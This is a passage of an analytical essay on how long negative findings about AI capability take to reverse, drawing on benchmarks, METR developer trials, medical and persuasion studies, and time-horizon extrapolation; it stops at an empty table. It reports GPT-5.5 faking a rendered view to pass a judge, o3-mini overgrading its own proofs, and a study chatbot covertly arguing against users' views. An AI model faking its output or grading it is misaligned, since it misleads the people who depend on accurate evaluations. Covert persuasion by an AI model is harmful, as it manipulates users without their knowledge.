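The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the next results as 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates this update to July 2026 and puts Fable 5 at 16.1%.

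With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval around the original 2.5% runs from about 1% to 5%. Opus 4.6's score falls inside that interval. Opus 4.8 is the first model whose interval lies entirely above it, though only barely, while Fable 5's interval of 12% to 21% is well above it. If Fable 5 marks the reversal, the publication lag and the model lag are both about eight months. The model lag runs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the three agents' named models, to Fable 5 in June 2026. If passing means completing half the projects, no model had passed by the July 2026 update, and the case is censored at about eight months.

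Some of the improvement came from better testing. For the July update, the researchers gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts before submission. They also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. Nobody has rerun the 2025 models under these conditions, so we don't know how much of the improvement over the eight months came from the models themselves. The researchers discuss three of Fable 5's projects in detail on the July page and consider none of them acceptable as finished work.

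### When a test stops measuring

Benchmarks offer many more cases than these, but a benchmark becomes saturated when models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models are equally hard to tell apart but their scores have stalled well below the maximum. A stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again when a new kind of model appears, as the obfuscated planning problems did.

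To measure how tightly the leaders bunch together, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best and divide it by the gap's expected random error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top models' scores are indistinguishable, and an index near 0 means the test still ranks them. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as though the test had √400 = 20 questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. This gives a standard error of about 10 points, an R of 0.39 and an index of 0.86, which they class as highly saturated.

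In a study of 60 benchmarks, 29 were at least highly saturated. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

The study supports a weaker claim than that nearly half of all benchmarks are beaten within two years. If the calculation included all 400 questions, the index in my example would be 0.05 instead of 0.86.

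The same change moved more than four-fifths of the 60 benchmarks into a different category, usually a neighbouring one, but their order stayed much the same. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may have stagnated. The study covers a single point in time, so it records how old each benchmark was but not when it became saturated.

Errors in answer keys also make a score of 100% a poor way to date a reversal, because even a model that can do every task may never reach it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, have errors. A model that knew every correct answer would be marked wrong on those questions and score about 93%. GPT-4.1's 90.2% is about 96% of that, and a score of 98% would suggest that the model had memorised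 the key. Programming tests have a similar problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, many of the tasks models often fail have automatic checks that reject correct solutions.

The table below uses Lee's figures for MMLU and a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The figures for PlanBench and the Remote Labor Index come from the sources above. Apex is a set of 12 contest problems from MathArena. "By" means that an earlier model may have reached the same result.

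| Benchmark | Released | Best early score | First model above 50% | Near the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3) | By March 2023 (GPT-4, 86.4%) | 2024 (GPT-4o, 88.7%) |
| PlanBench, ordinary Blocksworld | June 2022 | 0.6% (GPT-3) | By March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus, 59.3%) | September 2024 (o1-preview, 97.8%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini) | Not by early April 2026 (Gemini 3.1, 44.7%) | Not by early April 2026 |
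| Apex | August 2025 | 0%, by design | By April 2026 (GPT-5.5, 80%) | Not by May 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% (Manus) | Not by July 2026 (Claude Fable 5, 15.8%) | Not by July 2026 |

Models took up to 21 months to score above 50% on PlanBench, more than a year on Humanity's Last Exam, and at most eight months on Apex. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model was still far below 50% after about eight months. The five benchmarks differ too much in difficulty to show whether lags are getting shorter. Answering that would require a measure that tracks many models on one scale.

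### Did reasoning models shorten the lag?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses four such measures: a general capability index, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted several curves to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. A curve that overfits the earlier data tends to do badly on this check.

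On the first three measures, progress since 2023 has clearly sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best overall. The reasoning models' line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than that for a sudden break in 2024.

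The steeper slope shortens lags. If a test is a fixed distance beyond current models, doubling or tripling the speed of progress cuts the lag to a half or a third, so a null result that would have lasted 24 months at the old pace would last 8 to 12 at the new one. This is a reason to think that lags from before 2024 are too long to apply now, at least in mathematics and programming. The jump, however, happened once, and the 51 days between Llama 3.1 405B and o1-preview include all of it. A forecaster who treated that lag as typical would be assuming that a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models happens every couple of months.

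The lags that began after o1-preview are the safest to apply to future models. The cases above give three such lags. The lag was four months between publications for olympiad proofs, 11 to 14 months between models for larger planning problems, and about eight months by either measure for the first clear gain on freelance work. All three are at or below the short end of the one-to-three-year range in the digital hypothesis. But three cases are very few, and all are well known because the scores rose.

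Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check. Its three accelerating measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore train models on an enormous scale with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the successful ones are rewarded.

### Why benchmark lags run short

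Benchmark designers want to rank both today's models and next year's, so a test that every model already passes, or that every model will fail for a decade, is useless to them. They therefore choose tasks slightly beyond current models, and those are the tasks that models are most likely to pass next. Suppose the things AI can't yet do will become possible at an even rate over the next ten years. The average lag across all of them is five years, but if designers pick only tasks that will become possible in the first two years, they will observe an average lag of one year.

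Apex is an extreme example. MathArena's researchers took hard problems from 2025 contests, ran the leading models on them, and kept the 12 that no model solved. This guarantees an initial score of zero, but some of the failures may have been bad luck. If models have a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, 20 tries will all fail about 36% of the time, and the problem will enter the set. The same models would then score above zero on a second run. Bad luck in the first run could explain some of the rise from 0% to 80%, though surely not most of it.

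Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to score. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that tests often drift towards what is easiest to grade and away from what matters most. This preference shortens measured lags because developers can train on tasks that a program can check, and testers can run a new model on them within hours of its release. People must open and judge every project in the Remote Labor Index, so its results arrive months apart. In biology, a question set such as the Virology Capabilities Test is far easier to score than an experiment with living cells.

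Using AI as a judge would cut the cost, but it can produce reversals that never happened. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, when humans had given it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a view of a room that its crude 3D model could not have produced, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice. On the olympiad proofs that Petrov and colleagues studied, human graders gave o3-mini 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5, so there would have been no null result to reverse if it had been the grader. Automated grading of proofs has since improved, and by 2026 GPT-5.4's marks for the USAMO almost always matched the human ones.

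The Remote Labor Index is probably the benchmark here least affected by these biases, because its projects came from paying clients and people judge the results. Its best score still rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. But each project starts with a complete brief and ends with a set of files. Lee points out that in much real work, goals change, workers have to consult colleagues, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. No benchmark in the table measures how long models take to learn that kind of work.

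## How long do reversals take when AI assists a person?

When a person works with a model, the result depends partly on what the person asks, which answers they believe and how good they already were at the task. Most studies of biological uplift, including the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, test people working with a model, so lags from other trials of assisted people should be a closer guide to these studies than benchmark lags. But lags from such trials are much harder to obtain. Software, medicine and persuasion each have a well-known null finding from 2024 or 2025, and none has been reversed as clearly as the null finding for olympiad proofs.

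### Developers working on their own code

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial in software between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because each programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill mattered less than in a trial that splits 16 people into two groups.

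Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. This interval excludes any speed-up, whereas most null results are compatible with a benefit. The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were over-optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately.

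The null result is also narrow, because it covers only experienced developers working on code they know. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. Reading METR's result as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers was therefore wrong from the start. A reversal would have to show a gain for experienced developers on familiar code, which Becker and colleagues said better models might soon produce.

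METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. In February 2026, it reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

The slowdown had probably gone by late 2025, but the size of any speed-up remained unknown. If the two trials were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 19% longer and 18% shorter only about 2% of the time. However, they weren't fully independent, and the ten participants who returned may have differed from the other six to begin with.

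### How the control group eroded

METR calls its later data very weak evidence because by then many developers did not want to work without AI even half the time. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but a person 20 hours. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

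Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true average saving is 25%. If she holds back three of the five that AI speeds up, only two of the seven she submits will benefit, and the trial will measure a saving of 14%. With a better model, she would be tempted to hold back more tasks, so the measured saving could stay flat while the true saving grew.

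METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That seems right, but developers' reluctance to give up AI is weak evidence that it made them faster. In the first trial, developers were sure AI was helping even though it slowed them down, and some said that working with it took less effort.

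Control groups that work without AI are becoming harder to maintain, so researchers have turned to substitutes. METR had a language model estimate, from 5,305 records of its staff's sessions with Claude Code, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public work of 41 engineers on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. METR also surveyed people about how much AI helped them, asking separately about the speed and the value of their work.

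| Evidence | People | Result | Basis for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becker and colleagues, February–June 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time | Tasks randomly assigned to no AI |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | 18% less time | The same, with some tasks held back |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% less time | The same, with some tasks held back |
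| METR, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times as fast | A model's estimate |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 times as fast, 1.4 to 2 times the value (medians) | Their own estimates |
| Epoch AI, second quarter of 2026 | 41 Codex engineers | 8% of working days held over 24 hours of unassisted work, up from 2% a year earlier | A model's estimate, as an upper bound |

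The largest estimates come from the weakest comparisons. AI did improve over this period, but we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from that improvement and how much from the change in method. Survey respondents recalled that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, roughly when METR's first trial found that people using AI worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. If the gap between those figures is overstatement, and respondents overstated the benefit by the same factor in 2026, their figure of 2 for that year would shrink to about 1.3. That would still be a gain, but the comparison is rough because the two groups did different work and value isn't the same as speed.

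Another METR investigation, published in November 2026, examined Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimate is better evidence that AI helps skilled users, but it comes from one company's history and has no control group.

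METR's fixed-task pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone AI, so it measured progress between models instead of uplift. METR has also suggested shorter and better-paid experiments, or assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

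If the result for returning developers counted as a reversal, the publication lag would be seven months. The model lag would be at most about nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes the later release as widely regarded at the time as a large advance for programming agents. But the result is not a clear demonstration, so on METR's evidence the null is a censored case, with a publication lag of more than 16 months by December 2026. Even so, the null would be a poor guide to what developers can do now.

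### Physicians and GPT-4

In medicine, GPT-4 did well on its own but did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written descriptions of difficult cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that this difference was not significant either.

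GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases. It outscored the physicians who used conventional resources by 16 points, though the interval runs from 2 to 30. The same paper therefore reports a success for GPT-4 alone and a null result for physicians assisted by it.

A simple calculation shows how a strong model can leave its users' scores almost unchanged. Let *h* be the share of questions that a physician gets right alone and *q* the share that the model gets right. Let *a* be the chance that a physician who would have missed an answer adopts the model's correct one. If the model never talks anyone out of a right answer, then

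assisted score = h + (1 − h) × q × a

Goh and colleagues graded reasoning on a scale, so their scores are not really shares of right answers. If we treat them as shares, *h* is 0.74, *q* is 0.92, and the assisted score of 0.76 implies that *a* is about 0.08, which would mean that physicians adopted roughly one in twelve of the correct suggestions they needed. The trial's confidence interval allows any value of *a* up to about one in three.

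With *a* at 0.08, even a perfect model would raise the assisted score by only a fraction of a point. If physicians instead adopted half of the correct suggestions, their score with the same GPT-4 would rise to 86%. A null result like this one could therefore persist through several generations of better models, or it could reverse without a new model if physicians adopted more of the correct suggestions.

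The trial did not measure why physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, addressed the first explanation. It kept GPT-4 but gave it instructions designed for working with a clinician, and randomly assigned clinicians to test this setup. If a gain from that redesign counts as a reversal, the model lag is zero and the publication lag is about eight months, from October 2024 to June 2025. These lags would date an improvement in how people use the model and would not measure how fast models improve.

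Another trial found a benefit from GPT-4 without any redesign. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on what to do next for patients in five written cases, where there was often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. The researchers had finished the trial by April 2024 and posted the results that August, two months before the null result on diagnosis appeared in a journal. Deciding on treatment is a different task from making a diagnosis, so both results can be right. Counting the later result as a reversal would give a publication lag of minus two months and a model lag of zero.

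These trials all tested physicians, who can recognise many bad suggestions. Patients at home have less medical knowledge to contribute but may gain more from the help, so the null result on diagnosis isn't evidence for or against a benefit to the public.

### Persuasion and a mismatch of two years

Two studies of persuasion seem to fit the one-to-three-year hypothesis. One of them, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, June 2024), tested whether GPT-4 would persuade people better if it knew something about them. Participants read a short message on a political issue, which GPT-4 had either tailored to their personal and political characteristics or written for a general audience. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average and the general ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically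 significant.

This is one of the stronger null results in the record. Its p-value of 0.226 implies a confidence interval for the effect of tailoring from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better, so tailoring by GPT-4 could have helped only slightly on average over the four issues tested.

Two years later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. When each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, a conversation with AI raised giving by 21 pence and one with a canvasser by 7 pence.

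Pairing the two papers gives a publication lag of 24 months, but they measured different things. The 2024 null result was about tailoring messages, and the same paper found that GPT-4's general messages were persuasive. The 2026 experiments compared AI with people, used live conversations instead of single messages, and instructed the AI to persuade mainly by providing information, so a model could beat every debater without tailoring anything.

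The null result on tailoring has since been contested, but by December 2026 it had stood for 30 months without a clear reversal. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found an advantage for messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile, and a much larger 2025 study that found only small effects. A small effect may well lie within the range that the original 2024 null result allowed.

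Hackenburg and Margetts did not expect their null result to last. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they described it as a lower bound and agreed with critics that AI might yet make tailoring work. They may still be right. But the null may have lasted because the same facts persuade most people, in which case better models will not overturn it.

An early comparison of AI with people is a closer match for the 2026 experiments. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a September 2024 review, describes a study in which messages by Claude 3 Opus were no more persuasive than those written by laypeople. The null result must date from between March 2024, when Anthropic released the model, and September, so the publication lag to June 2026 is 21 to 27 months. This is an upper bound, because other studies had already found AI more persuasive than paid human persuaders. The model lag is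 probably no more than about 20 months, since Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have held their first conversations around November 2025 and could only have used models that existed by then.

The null result was also disputed from the start. The same review describes another study in which GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than political consultants did. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025. The analysis found AI about as persuasive as people on average, but results varied widely by model, topic and format.

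*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The 2026 experiments also suggest that AI's advantage comes from speed and volume. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters they had coached for eight hours. Older models were also fast, so some of the apparent progress since 2024 may come from letting AI hold a conversation. The switch from chatbots to agents complicated RAND's two cyber studies in a similar way.

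The best-matched pair of studies concerns political advertising. In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Earlier research had claimed that language models were no more persuasive than standard campaign practice. A team with some of the same members had set up a similar comparison in May 2025 for *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, so the publication lag between the two papers is ten months. The pair does not give a single model lag, because the later study tested all seven models together and some did much better than others.

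### When people don't have to listen

All these experiments showed people a persuasive message or had them take part in a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

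Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since AI could already persuade people in the same experiment, a more capable model might not change the covert result much. The limit may be how often people raise the subject, which can't be controlled by a model that addresses it only when they do.

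Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies. Tadepalli argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. Both arguments concern people's exposure to AI persuasion, so they don't contradict the finding that AI out-persuades experts in conversation.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The extra charitable giving had disappeared within about four and a half months. A study that measured only lasting changes could easily have reported a null result using the same models.

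### What the user adds to the lag

In persuasion trials, the AI writes every message, and the result is the change in the listener's opinion. In this respect the trials resemble tests of a model working alone. In software and medicine, a developer or physician has to notice a good suggestion and act on it before it can affect the result. This difference may help to explain why the AI's advantage was so clear in the persuasion trials. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two 2026 experiments exceeded the AI's average.

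Skill affects the lag in two ways. AI has less to add when people already know a task well, and METR's developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. People also get more from AI when they know how to use it. In the university hacking contest, the weakest participants kept repeating requests that had already failed, which suggests they lacked this skill. A null result may therefore last longer among experts than among beginners using the same model, and training could end the null in either group without a new model. Practice isn't certain to help, though, since Becker and colleagues found no clear learning effect over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

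Wrong answers matter more when a person has to deal with them. On a benchmark, a wrong answer just scores zero, whereas a user may waste time on it or believe it. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Asking the AI and checking its answer takes 20 minutes, and when the answer is wrong, the user spends another 15 trying to repair it before starting again by hand. The expected time is

20 + (1 − p) × 75 minutes

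where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. If *p* is 44%, the task takes 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than without AI. If *p* rises to 88%, it takes 29 minutes. A benchmark would show that the first model could already do the task nearly half the time, but its users would see no benefit until *p* passed about 47%. After that, the benefit would grow quickly. An assisted reversal can therefore come later than the unassisted one and still look sudden.

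That example assumes the user can tell when an answer is wrong. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that their partner had made things up. Developers misjudged even their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Users who can't tell good help from bad may adopt a weak model too early or ignore a strong one for too long, and asking them whether the model helped won't show which mistake they made.

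Trials of people assisted by AI are also slow. GPT-4 was 19 months old when Goh and colleagues published their null result in a journal, and OpenAI had already released o1-preview. Because there are so few trials, models can have a capability for many months before anyone tests for it.

In software, AI progress has lengthened the delay between a null finding and its reversal. METR expects randomized trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. The people who benefit most from AI are the first to refuse to work without it, so the most outdated null findings may be the hardest to overturn with a trial.

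## What lag do task-horizon growth rates predict?

Trials of people working with AI are too few and too slow to show how long most null findings last. Another approach is to measure how fast models improve at tasks of known difficulty, then calculate how long after one model fails a task a later model will succeed. METR's time horizon makes this possible. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double.

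### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. It measures the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of passing.

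An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually takes less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because a horizon is an average over many tasks, a null finding on a single task may last much longer or shorter than the horizon suggests.

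The fitted curve is

logit(p) = b × log₂(h/t)

where *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the model's horizon and *t* is the length of the task. The logit of *p* is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The slope *b* measures how strongly success depends on length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average of roughly 0.6 for its original set of tasks, which means that halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 23% of eight-hour tasks and 5% of 60-hour tasks.

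### From doubling time to waiting time

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, log₂(h/t) rises by 1 every *D* months for any fixed task, and the logit rises by *b*. The time that models need to go from success rate p₁ to success rate p₂ is therefore

waiting time = D × [logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)] / b

Suppose the best model in a null study succeeded 5% of the time. For a later model to succeed half the time, the logit of the success rate has to rise from −2.94 to 0. At 0.6 per doubling of the horizon, that takes 2.94/0.6 ≈ 4.9 doublings, or a 30-fold increase. The lag is roughly 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months and 34 months if it is 7, both within the one-to-three-year range of the digital hypothesis. If the doubling time is 20 months, the lag is more than eight years.

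If passing means 80% success, models need 7.2 doublings instead of 4.9. The lag becomes 26 months, 51 months or 12 years, depending on the growth rate, and only the fastest rate still gives a lag under three years. A weaker standard shortens the lag. A rise from 5% to 20% success, which a reasonably large test could distinguish from luck, takes about nine months at the fastest rate.

The formula does not include task length, so if a model succeeds 5% of the time on hour-long tasks and 5% of the time on some set of week-long tasks, the predicted wait is the same for both. The starting success rate matters a great deal, but null studies measure it badly. A model that fails 50 times out of 50 could have a true success rate of almost 6%, or of 0.1%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait for 50% success is 28 months from a starting rate of 1% and 41 months from 0.1%. Two models with those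 starting rates would probably both score zero in 50 attempts, so a score of zero does little to show how long the wait could be.

### How fast have horizons grown?

METR first published its trend in March 2025, finding that the task horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of this apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks, because the old suite had given 165 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) used longer and harder tasks and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

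That rate describes work that a program can check. METR also gave models tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A result from a single point in time doesn't give a doubling time, so the formula can't be applied to it.

METR's July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks is the best evidence on other fields. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were between 50 minutes and a few hours, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields. This is consistent with the growth rates, since a 50-fold increase takes 5.6 doublings, or 23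 months at four months each. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, because one test's designers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR measured it differently, by how long the car drives between failures, so a slope of 0.6 is only a guess. If the car is equally likely to fail in every minute of driving, going from 5% to 50% takes 2.1 doublings instead of 4.9, which is still three and a half years.

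*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

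The table applies the formula to these rates, assuming a slope of 0.6 throughout.

| Tasks | Estimate | Doubling time | Wait, 5% to 50% | Wait, 5% to 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software and research | METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 34 months | 51 months |
| Software and research | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 18 months | 26 months |
| Science questions, mathematics, programming | METR, July 2025 | 2–6 months | 10–29 months | 14–43 months |
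| Self-driving | METR, July 2025 | 20 months | 98 months | 144 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 39 months | 58 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 23 months | 34 months |

A cybersecurity forecaster who trusted the November 2025 estimate would have expected a null result at 5% success to last more than three years. Three months later, the same calculation gave less than two years. The doubling time itself changes, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed suggests it could shorten further. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check that finding.

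Gradual acceleration shortens a wait of a year or two only modestly. If the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 18-month wait falls to between 14 and 15 months. The same assumption can largely determine a forecast that spans decades. METR (2026) notes in a January post on the limits of time horizons that changing it moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer in one well-known model from 2028 to 2050.

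### Does the formula match what happened?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has figures for checking the formula against real work. It reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success therefore rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. The formula predicts a factor of 3.2, given a doubling time of 3.6 months and a slope of 0.6. At the observed rates, the success rate would take 16 to 20 months to rise from 5% to 50%.

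The agreement is surprisingly good, given that the formula's inputs came from benchmarks. But the comparison covers only one company over seven months, and the mix of tasks may have changed, since researchers probably give their agents harder work as the agents improve.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion from the same company's data. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations implied.

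A gap in levels means that real tasks start from a lower success rate than benchmark tasks of the same length, which is a reason to take the starting rate from the null study. The gap does not by itself change the waiting time. Slow growth at 80% is a bigger problem for the formula. OpenAI's numbers give some evidence of it, because success rose faster on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Comparing the two groups gives a slope of about 0.7 in March and 0.46 in October. With the October slope, going from 5% to 80% would take 34 months instead of 26, even with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The waits for 80% success are therefore less certain than those for 50%.

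The lags measured for models working alone provide a rougher check. The predictions below use doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months.

| Case | Change in success | Predicted wait | Model lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
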